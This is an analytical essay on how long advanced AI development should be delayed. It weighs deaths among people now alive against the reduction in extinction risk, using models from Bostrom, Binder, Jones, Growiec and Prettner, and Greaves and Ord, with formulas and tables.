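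Delay can still do harm when there is a bottleneck. If trials always take ten years after a discovery, making the discovery a year later delays the cure by a year. Delay does less harm when the discoveries would otherwise have waited in a queue. If laboratories and hospitals are already testing as many drugs as they can, having more candidates a year sooner may hardly help. If a one-year delay in AI postpones the cures by three months, it leads to about 15.5 million deaths, and the cut in risk needed to break even falls from 0.75 to about 0.19 percentage points.

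How many deaths a short pause in training would cause depends on similar questions. Suppose a leading company stopped training its most capable models for two weeks. About 2.4 million people would die around the world in that time. But the pause would cause that many deaths only if it delayed cures for everything that kills people by two weeks. This could happen if the company was going to be the first to build the AI that finds those cures and never made up the lost time. It wouldn't happen if a competitor built that AI first, or if the discoveries had to wait for clinical trials anyway.

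Even in the worst case, the pause would do as much good as harm if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3,500. Nobody can measure a change that small. But the company might use the two weeks to fix a flaw in how it contains its models, and Bostrom's plan relies on people being able to study a dangerous system safely before releasing it.

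## Delay, if future generations count too

Delaying advanced AI also postpones any benefits it would bring to people not yet born. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how large this loss might be if our descendants settle space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, contains ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each. Each second of delay would then prevent more than ten trillion lives, whereas about two people now alive die each second. If the stars instead powered computers running simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

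Despite this apparently overwhelming reason to hurry, Bostrom concluded that the total view favors safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. On the headcount of people now alive, the same delay had to lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points, which is 7.5 million times as much.

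The result doesn't depend on settling space. If humanity stayed on Earth for Sagan's ten million years, a year's delay would lose at most a ten-millionth of the future. Bostrom told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", and his readers took this advice seriously. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase now usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, rather than from expanding late.

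### The living in the 2003 paper

Bostrom's paper also considers a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, for whom extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. In principle, she cares about future people too. But almost anything that changes the future also changes which sperm meets which egg, and so who is born. Our choices therefore make hardly any future people better or worse off, so in practice she is concerned with people now alive.

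If no one now alive will live to see the new technology, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom put this loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't automatically come first. But he thought it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance to breakthroughs that would let some people now alive live long enough to benefit from space settlement. The expected benefit to them could be enormous if extra resources kept making their lives better. He admitted that Bill Gates doesn't seem much better off than many people of modest means, but future technology might let people use wealth to live much longer and increase their mental powers.

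Someone with this view needs AI to be developed quickly as well as safely, because humanity's survival does her no good if she dies first. In 2026, Bostrom modelled the problem from her point of view. He had planned to analyse it from the impersonal view as well, but left that for future work "which might never get done".

### When should the waiting stop?

The total view doesn't recommend waiting forever, because a war or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone in the meantime. Binder proposed a simple rule in 2021, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote. Suppose a successful launch secures humanity's future and a failed one ends it. If *h* is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, *p₀* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers it, then:

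*chance of a good future = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))*

The first factor is the chance that humanity lasts until the launch, *t* years from now, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Another year of waiting helps as long as it raises the second factor by a larger proportion than it lowers the first. The best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to:

*h ÷ (h + r)*

If other causes carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year and safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, this threshold is about 0.9%. If AI risk starts at 20%, humanity should wait about 29 years. Bostrom's basic formula, which counts only people now alive, gave eight months for the same starting risk and rate of safety progress. At today's death rate, about 1.6 billion of the people now alive would die during the 29-year wait.

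The length of the wait depends heavily on *h*, which nobody knows well. At 0.01% a year the wait is 51 years, and at 1% it is eight. A government that fears for its own survival may use the higher figure even if humanity as a whole faces the lower one. It would then launch while the risk from AI is still almost 9%.

If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, then under Bostrom's formula people now alive do best to launch at once, since they would die waiting. Binder's rule, which also counts future generations, gives a wait of 79 years.

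The rule leaves out the value of life before the launch. With an *h* of 0.1%, humanity could expect about a thousand more years without superintelligence, but those years have no value in the model because extinction comes eventually. Launching therefore ranks above never launching at almost any level of risk. *h* may also change over time. Aschenbrenner (2020), whose model Bostrom also describes, suggests that we live in a "time of perils", rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If so, faster growth could improve our long-run chances of survival even if it raises the risk for a while.

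### Counting both

Most people probably care about the living and about posterity. A simple way to combine them is to add a term to Bostrom's formula:

*value of a launch = expected life-years of people now alive + V × (1 − risk at launch)*

*V* is the value of all later generations, in life-years per person now alive. At a *V* of 1,400, later generations are worth as much as the long lives that a successful launch would give people now alive. This mixed model is only an illustration, and neither Bostrom nor Binder proposed it. The table uses a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year. The last column replaces Bostrom's pre-launch death rate of 2.5% a year with the real rate of 0.75%.

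| V | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait with the real death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 years | 18.6% | 11 years |
| 1,400 | 7 years | 9.5% | 18 years |
| 14,000 | 28 years | 1.1% | 36 years |

Even the largest *V* in the table is small by the standards of the total view. Sagan's 500 trillion future people, with 60 good years each, would live about 3.6 million years for every person now alive. At a *V* of 14,000, their lives count about 1/260 as much as ours, and at a *V* of 1,400, about 1/2,600 as much.

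The model leaves out other causes of extinction. If these carry a risk of 0.1% a year, the 28-year wait falls to 21 years, and no value of *V* justifies waiting longer than Binder's 29 years. The model also assumes that posterity loses everything if AI kills us, which overstates the loss if AI successors would have good lives.

A plan made today counts a child born in ten years as part of posterity, in the second term, but once she is born she will be one of the living and will want the cures too. If people redid the calculation every year for whoever was then alive, and kept *V* at 14,000, they would launch after about 22 years instead of 28. A government that wanted to keep to the original plan would have to bind its successors.

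### A 97% risk or 97% of people

By Bostrom's simplest test, a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone is as good as one that is certain to kill 97% of people. Either gives people 42 more years on average, slightly more than the 40 they would have without a launch. One reader used this result to argue against the test in an online discussion of the paper.

The reader argued that the certain deaths of 97% of people would be plainly horrible, and that a gamble with a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive is worse if future generations count even slightly. The certain deaths would leave 249 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild. So if we reject the certain deaths, we should also reject the gamble.

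Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology continue, even if the consequences are equally good. And a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal results, so someone who cares about equal results could think it better for everyone to share the same fate.

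These replies weaken the comparison, because part of the horror at the certain deaths may come from the deliberate killing or the inequality. But the case against the 97% figure doesn't depend on the comparison. Suppose posterity would be equally good, with a value of *V*, with or without superintelligence. Never launching is then worth 40 + *V*, while the gamble is worth 42 + 0.03*V*. The gamble is better only if *V* is below about two life-years per person, which would make the whole future of humanity worth no more than about two more years of life for each person now alive.

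However, counting future generations doesn't explain what is wrong with the certain deaths. If the survivors fully recovered, that launch would be worth 42 + *V* and would still pass.

### Do governments care about posterity?

Bostrom defended his focus on the living partly on the grounds that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and care relatively little even about people now alive in other countries. A critic answered that governments make rules on nuclear waste with future centuries in mind, and that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

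Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far less on such long-term protection than on benefits for current citizens, and often leave large debts to later generations. The critic agreed that governments don't treat future people as equals, but said this is very different from indifference to extinction. The critic seems right, because public debt is evidence that *V* is limited but not that it is zero, and even a fairly small *V* changes the best wait by years.

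Participants in another online debate guessed how much extra extinction risk people would accept to get AI's benefits a year sooner. One thought that common-sense values would allow about 0.1%. Another put it closer to 1%, citing falling birth rates and the money people spend on health care. A third doubted that any government would knowingly accept 0.1%, and guessed 0.01%.

If every death counts equally, accepting a year's delay to cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points implies that extinction is 7.5 times as bad as the deaths it involves. Accepting it for 0.01 points implies that extinction is 75 times as bad. But people who choose a low figure could also have reasons other than concern for future generations. The person who suggested 0.1% thought that most people mind deaths in old age much less than children's deaths.

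### Growth, longer lives and discounting

Economists have asked how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the answer depends mainly on how fast extra income loses its value. With *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. With a higher coefficient of *risk aversion*, such as 2 or 3, welfare has an upper limit, however high income rises.

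Jones supposes that AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year we use it. With logarithmic utility, society should use it for 40 years, by which time incomes have risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If the yearly risk is 2% and utility is still logarithmic, society shouldn't use AI at all. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4%.

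In his second model, society faces the whole risk at once and must decide whether to take it. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make a large difference because lower mortality and extinction risk are, in Jones's words, "in the same units". A person too rich to gain much from more money may still gain a lot from another century of life.

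In Jones's model, caring more about the future lowers the risk society should accept only if AI doesn't extend lives. In a version where income becomes infinite at once and the coefficient is 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% with them. Every later generation would live longer too, so the benefit grows along with the loss. In a simpler example, Jones assumes that the same number of people are born each year. If AI doubles everyone's lifespan, the population eventually doubles, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction in exchange.

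That result depends on the choice being now or never. If people could have the same long lives fifty years later at a tenth of the risk, almost all of the benefit would remain, because fifty years is a tiny part of a future that lasts millions of years. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered. Houlden's (2024) extension of ‘The AI Dilemma’ adds pauses to the model, and a 2025 correction to its code showed that some pauses are worthwhile.

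Discounting future welfare removes most of this reason to wait. At a discount rate of 1% a year, welfare that stays at today's level forever is worth only 100 times this year's welfare, and at 5% only 20 times. In Binder's rule, a discount rate has the same effect as an extra risk of extinction, so we can add it to *h*. A rate of 1% cuts the 29-year wait to seven years, and a rate of 3% eliminates it. These figures exaggerate the effect, because the rule leaves out the value of life before the launch.

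Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are much more cautious than Jones. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of 30% under well-behaved AI, and leave out any gains from longer lives. They find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28% with a discount rate of 3% and a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, but up to 45% with logarithmic utility.

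Growiec and Prettner's low figure depends heavily on how they measure consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum for survival. With a coefficient of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. Jones uses 6 years, based on estimates of what Americans will pay for safety. With that value, Growiec and Prettner's formula would allow a risk of about 16%.

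Another of their results is more robust. Even with logarithmic utility, society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because, at 30% growth a year, consumption increases eightfold in about seven years. Apart from the hardship at the start, society would be living about seven years behind the richer path.

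### Why fear of extinction can make people impatient

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) treats the risk of extinction as a reason to discount the future. A selfish person discounts next year's consumption because she might be dead by then, and it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself can ignore her own mortality if the population is stable, because they will enjoy the consumption she misses. But extinction would leave no descendants to enjoy it, so she still discounts for that risk.

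If people come to believe that extinction is more likely, they should become more impatient and less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. For example, a society that faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year can expect to last about 1,000 years, so removing an additional, one-off risk of 1% today gains it ten years on average. If the yearly risk is 1%, the society can expect to last only about 100 years, and removing the same one-off risk gains it only one year on average.

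Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure will lower the continuing risk. This exception is large, because a safety programme that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% would make the expected future ten times as long. A high risk can therefore also be the best reason to act. Their paradox applies mainly to people who think that surviving one danger will only leave them exposed to the next.

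### Choosing while unsure

If you are unsure whether future generations count, you still have to decide how long to delay AI. One option is to follow whichever view seems most likely. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, object that if you spread your confidence over many theories, the most likely one might have only a 10% chance of being true. You could then choose something you are 90% sure is much worse than the alternative.

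They prefer to weight each theory's verdict by the theory's probability and by how much is at stake if it is true. To do this for the total view and a view that counts only people now alive, we can assume that a year of good life for a living person is worth the same on both. The theories then differ only in whose years count. Greaves and Ord consider an action that benefits the living but makes extinction more likely, and show that if the future population is large enough, the total view determines the choice even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

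In the mixed model, the probability that the total view is true multiplies *V*. On Sagan's figures, a probability of one in a thousand makes *V* about 3,600. If other causes carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait is then 12 years instead of eight months. The best wait rises to 25 years at a probability of one in a hundred, and to 29 years if the total view is certain.

Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who will take this as proof that the method is wrong, since a view that someone almost rejects determines what she does. The method also needs a common scale for comparing views, which isn't always available. They compare four people with a welfare of 50 each and sixteen people with 25 each. The first group is better by 25 on the average view, and the second is better by 200 on the total view, so someone who finds the views equally likely should choose the second.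 But if we multiply the average view's figures by a million, which doesn't change the view itself, she should choose the first.

Someone who rejects the total view may still reach similar conclusions. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, if enough people or other beings exist whom our choices can't affect, the average view has nearly the same implications as a critical-level view, on which the number of future people can matter a great deal. On some views, though, a large future is bad. If someone thought Sagan's 500 trillion lives were equally likely to make the world better or worse by the same amount, *V* would be zero and she would again count only the people now alive.

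It may be more useful to look for a wait that is good on both views. With Bostrom's original death rate, a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the choices look like this:

| Wait | Life expectancy of people now alive | Chance that AI doesn't cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1,121 years | 81% |
| 5 years | 1,094 years | 88% |
| 10 years | 1,023 years | 93% |
| 28 years | 708 years | 99% |

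Lengthening the delay from eight months to five years lowers the life expectancy of people now alive by 27 years, out of more than a thousand, and raises humanity's chance of surviving by seven percentage points. Lengthening it from ten years to 28 lowers their life expectancy by 315 years and raises the chance of survival by six points. Someone who gives future generations even a little weight should therefore readily accept the first few years of delay, but will find the last 18 much harder to justify to the people who would die during them. With the real death rate, a delay of about 11 years would be best for the living themselves, so up to that point their interests don't conflict with those of future generations, provided that the delay makes AI safer.
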